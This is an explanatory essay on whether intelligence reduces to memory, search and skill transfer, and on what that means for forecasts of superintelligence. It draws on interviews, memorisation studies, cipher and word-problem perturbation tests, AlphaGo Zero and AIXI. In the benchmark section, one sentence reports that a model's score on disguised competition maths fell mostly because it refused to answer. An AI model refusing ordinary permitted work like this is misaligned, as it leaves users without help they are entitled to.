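# Whether intelligence reduces to memory, search and skill transfer, and what the answer means for forecasts of superintelligence

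## What it means to say that intelligence is memory, search and skill transfer

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have never agreed on one definition of intelligence. Some people who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) use a simple one, in which an intelligent system stores a great deal, searches through possible answers, and applies what it learned on old tasks to new ones. The reductive account is the claim that intelligence consists only of memory, search and skill transfer.

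Computers can already remember, search and transfer skills to some degree, and engineers know how to give them more data to store and more computation to search with. If intelligence reduces to these three abilities, reaching superintelligence may mostly require more data and computation. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces this definition to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Critics of the reductive account object that it wrongly treats retrieving an answer as understanding it, or skill as the ability to learn.

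### A cook's example

Retrieval means producing an answer, or a method for reaching it, by recalling something stored, exactly or approximately. A cook does this when she remembers the recipe for hollandaise. Search means generating candidate answers or steps and choosing among them by a test or an estimate of their value. If the lemons are sourer than usual, the cook searches by mixing a few small variations, tasting each and keeping the best. Skill transfer means using what was learned on one task to perform or learn another. The cook does this when she makes a dessert that is new to her and whisks its egg yolks over gentle heat, as she does for hollandaise.

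A cook's skill is her level of performance on a given dish, however she acquired it. Learning efficiency is how much new skill she gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. A cook with twenty years in kitchens may have more skill than an apprentice and still learn more slowly. Understanding is having a model of a subject that supports explanation and correct inference in changed conditions. A cook who knows that egg sets when it gets too hot can explain why a sauce split and work out what to do on a stove she has never used. Some philosophers require more than this for understanding. Reasoning is reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that depend on the problem at hand.

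Most of the current argument concerns large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. A model's training distribution is the range of material that developers train it on, and a task outside that range is unfamiliar to the model. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering a question, not the computation used to train it. For the cook, the training distribution is every dish she has made or read about, and test-time compute is the few minutes she spends tasting a dish before serving it.

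### Branwen's version, and Patel's objection

Gwern Branwen gave the clearest recent statement of the reductive account in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. Branwen is a pseudonymous researcher and writer who argued early that language models would keep improving as developers made them larger. Patel, a podcaster, interviewed him in August 2024 and asked what a grand theory of intelligence would look like. Branwen answered that "all intelligence is, is search over Turing machines".

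A Turing machine is an idealised computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, and a finite table of rules fixes what it does at each step. The device is crude, but for any program that an ordinary computer can run, some Turing machine computes the same thing. A reader therefore loses little by putting "programs" where Branwen put "Turing machines". To search over programs is to try many of them and keep the ones that fit the problem. Training a neural network can count as a case of this, since each setting of the network's internal numbers makes it a slightly different program, and training moves step by step towards settings that do better. (The theoretical limit of the idea is AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computation.)

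Branwen concluded in his interview with Patel that there is no master algorithm and "no special intelligence fluid", only a tremendous number of special cases that people learn and encode in their brains. He did not use the formula of memory, search and skill transfer, but his account includes all three. Search finds the small programs, and the brain stores them and recombines them to deal with new problems, which is what psychologists mean by fluid intelligence. He gave recombination only one sentence, though a critic would want to know how a brain picks the right pieces for a problem it hasn't seen before.

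Patel was not convinced. His clever friends' intelligence felt to him like "a general horsepower kind of thing". They seemed to be more capable whatever the subject, rather than to have learned more tricks, and that fits a master algorithm better than a collection of special cases.

Branwen replied that more intelligent people simply have more compute, with which they search over more programs for longer. He pointed out that no one has found an "IQ gland", a spot in the brain where an injury would wipe out fluid intelligence and nothing else. He also argued that from a large neural network one can typically extract a small one that does a particular task equally well. In his own copy of the transcript he later added a comparison with graphics chips. New chips train far smarter networks than old ones, yet they know no secret method and only multiply more numbers faster. An old chip can run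 the finished network and give the same results, if the user is prepared to wait. (*Gwern*, the transcript on Patel's site, lacks the comparison.)

This answers part of the objection. Compute is a general resource, so a brain with more of it should do better at nearly everything, which is what Patel noticed in his friends. Branwen can accept that some brains have more compute and still deny that there is a master algorithm. The absence of an "IQ gland" is weaker evidence, since a general ability could be spread across the whole brain.

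The answer leaves out how the search is guided. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits, so a learner that tried programs blindly, shortest first, would have to double its computation for every extra digit in the program it was looking for. Even a tiny program of 200 digits would be out of reach of any computer. Brains and neural networks don't search this way. Something steers them towards promising candidates, and two learners with equal compute could differ in how well they steer. The comparison of graphics chips doesn't show this difference, because both chips run the same training procedure.

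Branwen could reply that good steering may be one more thing that search discovers. Elsewhere in the interview he argued that researchers find good algorithms largely by trial and error, which takes compute, so compute comes first. But a steering method that helps across many subjects starts to resemble the master algorithm whose existence he denied. He was also less certain than his slogan suggests. Asked about the biggest unresolved tension in his views, he named the relation between human and machine intelligence. GPT-4 (a language model of 2023) had memorised so much without being creative, he said, while people remember very little and still seem smart. He said that on some days he argues that language models need fewer examples than humans do, and on other days he argues the opposite.

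### Two rivals and a list

One rival account identifies intelligence with learning efficiency. Its supporters judge a system's performance by how much prior knowledge and practice it needed, because a large enough store of answers can imitate any skill. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a measure of this kind in 2019. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), an announcement from ARC Prize, which runs contests on such tests, describes a test in the same spirit. It puts the player in unfamiliar environments resembling video games, some of which the organisers keep hidden so that no one can memorise them. The player has to explore and sometimes work out what the goal is. A defender of the reductive account may answer that efficient learning is only well-directed search plus broad skill transfer. That may be right, but a defender who says so concedes that the quality of the search matters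 as well as the amount.

The other rival view identifies intelligence with understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 account by the researchers Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, which describes understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, where concepts are internal models of outside things and of oneself. A cook with this kind of knowledge can tell which steps of a recipe affect the result and which are habit. The field "remains deeply divided" on whether language models have anything like it, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The disagreement is partly about what "understanding" means. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that humans have. Someone can consistently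 hold that a machine has the functional kind but lacks the experiential kind.

A third approach lists what an intelligent system must be able to do, rather than looking for an essence. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) made such a list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They named eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They added two that combine several of these, problem solving and social cognition. They propose to test a system on each of the ten faculties, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report what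 share of those people the system outperforms. The result is a profile with ten entries. They regard a serious weakness in any one faculty as a sign that the system will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

The ten faculties listed by Burnell and colleagues do not refute the reductive account, because the list deliberately describes what a system accomplishes and leaves open how it does so. Several entries fit the account readily. Memory is on the list, they describe planning as building and pruning a decision tree, which is search, and analogical reasoning looks much like transfer. Other entries are harder to fit. They remark that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning, so a system that reaches the right conclusion by recognising a familiar question has not shown that it can reason. Metacognition is harder still to place, though a reductionist might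 say that judging one's own errors is just the test that any search needs. Burnell and colleagues also note that many current systems learn only during training or within a single context, and hold that a robust system should go on learning and keep what it learns.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that general intelligence comes down to any single quantity. They take it to be the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and argue that any way of weighting those goals into one score is arbitrary, because an equally plausible formula would rank the same systems differently. Their view is closer than it looks to Branwen's, on which people differ only in compute. If a mind is a collection of special cases, we should expect it to be superb where search found good programs and poor where it did not, however much compute went in. Very uneven abilities are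 therefore compatible with a single input such as compute.

### Three things "reduces to" can mean

Much of the argument over the reductive account comes from running together claims that need different evidence.

The identity reading is that intelligence is nothing more than memory, search and skill transfer. A single convincing example of an unintelligent system with all three in abundance would refute it. The sufficiency reading is that the three components, if developers scale them up, are enough for any performance that matters. Refuting it would require a performance that matters and stays out of reach however much the components are scaled up. The measurement reading, the most modest, is that these components are what a forecaster can measure, whatever else intelligence may involve.

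None of these readings guarantees the others. If intelligence consists only of the three components, but finding some answers takes more computation than anyone will ever have, then the identity reading is true and the sufficiency reading is false. The reverse is true if machines can match every useful thing that physicists produce, by quite different means, while human intelligence contains some further ingredient. Branwen worded his claim as identity, but his evidence bears on sufficiency. He cited the success of scaling, above all the jump in ability from the language model GPT-2 to the much larger GPT-3, which he called the crucial test. That jump is a reason to expect still larger models to perform better, but it is little evidence of what intelligence consists of.

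Even the measurement reading has problems. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can look up events on the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures only its ability to search, not its memory. They also warn that a high score is poor evidence of general intelligence when the system has already seen the test items or their solutions. They find large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, so a forecaster who relies on today's tests will know more about a system's stock of facts than about how well it learns.

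A forecast of superintelligence needs only the sufficiency reading, so it can hold even if intelligence is not identical to memory, search and skill transfer. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considers an objection he attributes to John Searle and Ned Block, that a machine could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind or intelligence. Chalmers thinks the objection fails, but his forecast does not depend on that. He defines intelligence by behaviour alone for this purpose, and observes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent". An earlier definition in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) also leaves open how a superintelligence works and whether it has experiences.

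This move disposes of understanding only in the sense that makes no difference to behaviour. If a cook can cope with a strange stove because she grasps why sauces split, then a rival who has only recipes and patience will do worse on it. Similarly, a machine that lacks experiential understanding need not do worse at any task, but one that lacks functional understanding would do worse wherever conditions depart from its training distribution. Memory, search and transfer may, at sufficient scale, produce a working model of the subject by themselves, in which case understanding is not an extra ingredient and the forecast stands. If they do not, a system could keep improving at everything that resembles its training and still stall on new science, and Bostrom counts scientific creativity among the fields in which a superintelligence must far outdo the best human minds.

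## Memory: what models store and how they reuse it

Language models store a great deal, and critics often object that a model that answers well may only be reciting. The strength of this objection depends on what the model has stored.

There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, so a table of the products of every pair needs 90,000 × 90,000 = 8.1 billion entries, or about half that if it lists each pair in only one order. The table is always right, but six-digit numbers need another table a hundred times as large. Long multiplication needs only a few lines of instructions and the hundred products of single digits. Multiplying two five-digit numbers this way takes 25 of those products, plus some carrying and adding, and the same instructions work for numbers of any length.

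Interpolation lies between the table and the procedure. It estimates an answer from stored examples on either side of it. Suppose a clerk keeps only the products of whole thousands, 8,100 of them. For 34,127 × 52,881, the nearest entry is 34,000 × 53,000, or 1,802,000,000. The right answer is 1,804,669,887, so the clerk is off by about 0.15%, with the first three digits correct and the other seven wrong. Blending the four nearest entries in the right proportions would give the exact answer, but finding those proportions requires multiplying 127 by 881. The blending rule therefore contains a smaller multiplication, which makes it hard to tell where estimating from examples stops and following a procedure starts.

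The clerk's recall counts as retrieval whether it produces an answer, some neighbouring answers or a method, but the method also works for cases that nobody stored.

A neural network can end up at either end of this range, depending on what it trains on. *ALICE* (2025) trained models with 85 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to solve cryptograms, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, such codes, too many to store in a table. The number of training examples stayed fixed while the number of different codes in them varied. Models trained on about 1,500 codes solved new ones almost perfectly, but those trained on 1,000 did not learn to do so reliably. The models that saw fewer codes made fewer errors on their training material, so a good score on familiar material is weak evidence that a model has learned the general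 method.

### How much fits in a model

A large language model cannot hold its training text word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and a training text of 15 trillion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At their rate such a model has room for 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread over the training text, that comes to

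(3.6 × 8 × 10⁹) ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.0019 bits per token.

For every 520 tokens, or roughly a page, the model has room for about one bit, which is enough to record one coin toss.

Ordinary text is far too unpredictable for a model to store in 0.0019 bits per token, even if the model has learned English and stores only what it can't predict, as good compression does. To fit the text into that space, general knowledge of the language would have to give the correct next token a probability of about 99.9% on average.

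Morris and colleagues got their figure by training models on random strings, which contain no general pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so specifying one takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits each string would take to encode using the model's probabilities, and counted the reduction from 704 bits as memorised. As they added more strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity.

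The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so a model with 8 billion is at least 400 times larger than any tested. The estimate is also a lower bound, since training may not find the best use of the available space. The average was 3.51 bits when each parameter took up 16 bits of computer memory, and only 3.83 when it took up 32. The figure also depends on the set-up. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found about 2 bits per parameter for facts that a model had seen 1,000 times, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 for small networks that memorised random labels. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even if the model could use all 32 bits of every parameter for storage, it would have 0.017 bits per token, which is still far too few.

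A model has room for a large store of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. A model can also hold passages verbatim if its training text repeats them often enough. When Morris and colleagues trained models on a large body of deduplicated real text, the models could complete passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen, so the completions came from general patterns rather than a stored copy.

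### Answers or methods

Models don't have the capacity to store a complete table, but their compressed store could work more like the clerk's round numbers or more like long multiplication. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) looked for evidence in the training text. The researchers gave two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones each. The mathematical questions included sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines and linear equations. The researchers then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

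Influence here means how much the probability of the model's answer would change if one document had counted slightly more or less in training. Measuring it exactly would require retraining the model without the document, which is impractical to do 5 million times, so Ruis and colleagues used a mathematical approximation.

The 500 most influential documents included one with the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The sample did include documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents ranked below the top 500. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to slope questions with different numbers. The top 100 documents included an explanation of how to calculate a slope, in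 code or as a formula, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger.

This is what one would expect if the models had stored a method. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the 5 million documents are a small sample of the training text, and rare documents with the exact answers might lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly failed to show the same pattern. They also chose kinds of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the result covers only mathematics that was easy for the models. They claim only that models can, in principle, work from procedures, and may still retrieve answers in other cases. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) provides more direct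 evidence, because the researchers changed the training data itself. Training first on the output of simple algorithms improved particular algorithmic skills later.

### Fetching a program and composing one

A critic can accept all of this and still call it memory, as Chollet did in a 2024 conversation with Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He described a language model as a "big interpolative memory", a very large curve that training fits to data. In his view, it stores both facts and small programs for solving familiar kinds of problem. When Patel brought up GSM8K, a set of school word problems on which models were then scoring about 95%, Chollet replied that it was a memorisation benchmark.

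Patel read out one of the problems. In a class of 30, a fifth of the pupils are 12, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. It seems odd to say that a model has memorised this answer if the problem wasn't in its training data.

Chollet answered that it depends on what one means by reasoning. It may mean fetching, where the solver recognises the type of problem, recalls the program for it and runs it with the new numbers. Here the program is to subtract each fraction of the total from the total. Reasoning may also mean composing, where the solver has no program for the problem and has to build one on the spot from pieces of programs it does have. Chollet accepted that fetching could be called a kind of reasoning, but he thought composing was much harder and that language models did hardly any of it. If he is right, storing more programs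 would make a model more skilful without making it more intelligent.

Patel objected that when a child can solve any algebra problem you give her, people say she has learned algebra, not memorised it, and he asked why a model that does the same should be described differently. Chollet accepted the comparison. He said that a child who learns to add is memorising a program, and that "what you learn in school is mostly memorization".

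That answer is consistent, but it makes "only memory" a much weaker criticism. If memory in this sense covers school mathematics, it also covers a good part of skilled work, and Chollet agreed that memory could automate almost any job whose demands never change. His distinction still holds despite Patel's objection. As Patel himself remarked, somebody had to work out how to add before anyone could teach it, and that person had no stored program to retrieve.

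Composing also needs memory, as Chollet said, because the solver must have pieces to combine. It then tries combinations until one solves the problem, which is search. Someone who thinks intelligence reduces to memory, search and skill transfer can therefore accept the distinction between fetching and composing without adding a fourth component. The remaining dispute is about how much composing current models do, and Chollet described people as always somewhere on a spectrum between pattern matching and reasoning.

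### Changing a familiar problem

Chollet backed up his view with an example that others could check. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW (*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, 2024). Some shifts are far more common online than others. McCoy and colleagues noted in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that people in puzzle forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. Chollet claimed that models could handle shifts of 3 or 5 but would fail at 9, because they had memorised particular cases instead of learning the general algorithm, which works for any shift.

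Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models on all 25 possible shifts, with 25 coded strings for each. A model that knew only the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13 would score 12%. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 405B scored 44% and GPT-4o scored 80%. Both models date from 2024, and both decoded strings with less common shifts, though not reliably. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025 trained to write out long working before it answers, reached 98.4% at its highest setting. Chollet's claim is false for o3-mini, because it made only ten errors in 625 attempts, and even if all ten fell on a single shift, it still decoded 15 of the 25 strings for that shift.

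Chen and colleagues used letter sequences that are common in text, but a model may do worse when the answer is unlikely. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, had found this with o1, an earlier reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. When the answer was likely, o1 did about as well with the rare shift of 12 as with the common shift of 13. Its accuracy on the two shifts differed only when the answer was less likely.

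Random strings are a further test, and they are hard to memorise because there are about 8 billion strings of seven letters alone. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B decoded almost no random strings. They failed even at the familiar shift of 3, so an unfamiliar shift can't explain the failures. A bias towards likely text fits the results better. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, did decode its example, though its working included repeated remarks that the correct answer made no sense in English. It then failed to encode a text with a shift of 3. Models had trouble with harder ciphers for longer. *CipherBank* (2025) records reasoning failures by o1 and DeepSeek-R1, among others, on the Vigenère cipher, in which the shift changes from letter to letter according to a keyword.

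In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues applied the same kind of test to school word problems. Their test, GSM-Symbolic, turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which the names and numbers can vary while the solution keeps its form, as *LPDS* (2026) describes it. Models were less accurate on the altered problems. Adding a single clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to the summary in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning, and many people have since cited the test as proof that language models recite from memory.

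The evidence for that conclusion now looks weaker. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 models whose parameters are public, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Performance changed significantly for only 8 of the 20. They also found that the altered problems tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder even for someone who knows the method. Among the 8 models, some lost track of which number belonged to which thing, while others were poor at arithmetic.

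Newer models are more robust on these problems, but not immune. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* used the same 100 problems and found that distracting material made only GPT-4o mini collapse, while newer models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained stable. However, *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes both the meaning of a problem and its numbers, and the combination produced the largest drops in performance across its models, which included o3 and the GPT-5 series. Small models trained on the written reasoning of larger ones are even less robust. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), their accuracy varied widely between versions of one simple problem that differed only in inessential details.

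Researchers also use counterfactual tasks, which change a convention rather than the numbers. In base nine, for example, 14 + 27 is 42, but a model that merely repeats what usually follows "14 + 27" will answer 41. According to Ruis and colleagues, older work on brittle reasoning, which includes tasks of this kind, agreed that success depended on how often similar problems appeared in the training text. The o1 study by McCoy and colleagues shows how far that dependence had shrunk by late 2024. o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. It also sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into the usual order, but it did clearly better with the usual order when the researchers made the task harder by choosing words that all began with *i*.

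*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) extends these alterations to harder mathematics. It takes problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME, an American competition for school students, and disguises the text in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while models with public parameters lost far more. Claude 4.6 Opus dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Similar disguises could have very different effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text snaked across the page horizontally, but 65% when it snaked vertically.

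In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors also lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy, by an average of almost 15 percentage points in its thinking mode and by less in its standard mode. Longer reasoning did not recover the lost accuracy. But typing errors hinder both a reader who understands the problem and one who only recognises it, so this result is weaker evidence about memory than a loss caused by changing the numbers would be.

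All the tests with disguised text have a further weakness, which is that a model could recognize the original problem and recall its stored answer, because the answer hasn't changed. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, found signs that AIME 2024 problems had leaked into training text. Templates with new numbers avoid this weakness because they change the answer. But the GSM-Symbolic templates have been public since 2024, and developers may have trained models on similar problems. Searching the training text for copies of a test can't rule out leaks, because, as Ruis and colleagues point out, rephrased copies can escape the search and still raise a model's score.

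Fresh random ciphers are a cleaner test. On them, the better reasoning models behave as if they had a procedure, though familiar answers can still lead them into error. This is evidence against a lookup table of stored answers, but it doesn't show whether the models retrieve a known method or compose a new one, because the training text explains shift ciphers and fractions many times. Distinguishing the two requires problems whose method nobody has written down, which ARC tests aim to provide.

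### New experience

A model stores information in its parameters during training, and those parameters normally don't change when people use it afterwards. Within a conversation, the model can use whatever the text contains, including rules that are new to it, but it keeps none of that for the next conversation.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores models against a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, each weighted 10%, drawn from a leading psychological theory of human cognition. GPT-5 scored 57% in total, up from 27% for GPT-4. It scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge but, like GPT-4, 0 for long-term memory storage. The storage tests cover things most people do without effort, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday, or laying out a balance sheet to a standard they discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored 4 out of 10 for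 retrieval from long-term memory. They produced ideas and words fluently but got no points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false claims stated confidently as fact.

The scheme weights its scores equally, so a system that retains nothing between sessions loses only ten points, which makes the gap look small. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent at all. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, writing that a system with 90% overall and zero for storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the scores with averages that a single very low score pulls down sharply, so a model's knowledge can't make up for its missing storage.

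Developers can work around the problem by putting yesterday's notes into the text the model reads today, or by letting it look things up in a database. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as contortions that hide the weakness. Long notes take a lot of computation to process, can overload the model's attention, and become impractical when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated context.

A score of zero may be too harsh for a model that keeps good notes, since many people with poor memories get by that way. But notes contain only what someone thought to write down. A cook who makes hollandaise every day for a month gets better at it in ways her diary doesn't record. Reading a month of notes gives a model more information but doesn't change its parameters.

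Continual learning means changing a model's parameters as experience comes in. This is difficult because training a network on new material tends to overwrite some of the old. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest attaching a small module that keeps adjusting while the main network stays fixed. Models can adjust during use. Chollet told Patel that the best language-model entry on his puzzles in 2024 retrained a version of the model for every puzzle, and would have scored 1 or 2% without this step. But retraining separately for each puzzle does not build up a lasting store, and Burnell and colleagues found that many systems still lacked one in 2026.

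The lack of lasting storage is awkward for the reductive account but doesn't refute it. Lasting storage is memory by any definition, so a defender can treat its absence as unfinished engineering. But a forecaster who relies on the account can't assume that developers have already supplied memory, however many facts a model can recite.

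## Search: finding answers that are not stored

A solver with neither an answer nor a method in memory can still try things and check whether they work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, argued in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, that intelligent systems solve problems by searching in this way. In the scheme they made standard, a search has four parts: the situations a solver can be in, called states; the moves from one state to another; a goal test that shows when to stop; and a rule for choosing what to try next.

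The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states, because each disk can be on any peg and disks on the same peg must be stacked in order of size. Each state allows at most three moves. The goal test is whether all the disks are on the third peg, and the shortest solution takes seven moves.

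The simplest rule for choosing is to try every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on. This always finds a shortest solution, but most of the work is wasted. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for guessing which states are promising, such as preferring those with more disks on the third peg. That preference is misleading here, because the seven-move solution puts the smallest disk on the third peg at the first move and has to take it off again at the third.

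Newell and Simon saw a problem as something that would take a great deal of search without the relevant knowledge, and they thought intelligence consists largely in avoiding that search. Their view is relevant to the gap in Branwen's claim that more intelligent people simply search more, because it emphasizes how the search is steered.

### What good judgment is worth

A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, counting each player's move as one turn. Looking *d* turns ahead therefore means examining 35^*d* positions, which is 1,225 for two turns and about 1.8 billion for six. A computer ten times as fast can look only

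log 10 ÷ log 35 ≈ 0.65

of a turn further. Now suppose the program has learned to pick out the 3 moves worth considering. Ten times the compute then buys log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 extra turns, and the original 1.8 billion positions reach 19 turns ahead instead of 6.

But the judgment has to be very good. If it includes the best move among its three 95% of the time, the chance that it never discards the best move in 19 turns is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. Good programs usually devote most of their search to the likely moves and a little to the rest.

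AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, combined a neural network with search. The network took in a position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. The search used the probabilities to choose which lines of play to explore and the estimates to judge where those lines led, and it put more effort into the lines that were turning out well. The program learned only from games against itself. Training on those games adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the moves the search had settled on. This stored the results of search in the program's memory, which then guided a better search.

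David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much the network and the search each contributed, using Elo ratings, a scale on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. When the network played its first choice without looking ahead, the rating fell to 3,055. If the formula holds over so wide a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Its rating was still close to the 3,144 of the first version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion with the help of search. Much of the skill was therefore in the network, but the network had acquired it by imitating search.

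Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), drew a general lesson from cases like chess and Go in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that over seventy years of AI research, methods that exploit growing computation had eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He named search and learning as the two techniques that seem to scale without limit. This history supports the reductive account. But the chess arithmetic suggests that compute yields little when used for blind search, and much more when used for learning where to look. Go was also a favourable case, because its rules specify every legal move and determine the winner of every game.

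### Search without any limit on computation

If computation cost nothing, a searcher would need no judgment at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, worked out what such an agent would be like. They started from informal definitions of intelligence by experts, condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

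π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions. μ is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a job, that returns a new observation and a reward after each action. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The score, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

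The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments the most weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justified this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it could only play chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward gets a higher score.

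AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It remembers everything it has observed and searches through all programs for environments that fit those observations, weighting each by its simplicity. It then searches through all possible futures to work out the expected reward of every course of action, and takes the first step of the best one.

Nobody can build AIXI. Finding K(μ) means finding the shortest program with a particular output, and some of the shorter candidates will run forever. Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop, so a candidate that has run for a year without stopping might still be the right one. Legg and Hutter admit that even if K were computable, calculating the expected rewards would be infeasible.

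Another weakness of the formula is that K depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program. Legg and Hutter note that switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed amount, which they expect to be small. But K is an exponent in the formula, so even a 20-bit change can alter an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that any weighting of goals is arbitrary therefore applies here too.

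One could also object that "search over programs" is too general to explain anything. The phrase describes evolution, the training of a neural network, and a burglar trying combinations on a safe. A description that fits every process ending in a working procedure can't explain why one searcher does better than another. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't explain this either, because they deliberately place no limits on how an agent works inside and score only what it achieves.

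The objection shows that the slogan doesn't explain intelligence, but it is less effective against the sufficiency reading. Hutter proved that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this, so with unlimited computation nothing beyond memory and search is needed. But real systems have limited computation, and the interesting part of their intelligence is whatever lets them avoid nearly all of the computation AIXI requires.

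### How reasoning models search in text

A language model passes its text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so the amount of step-by-step work it can do per token is the same for easy and hard problems. Reasoning models get round this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back as they continue. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes theoretical work showing that an idealised model can imitate a Turing machine for as many steps as it writes out.

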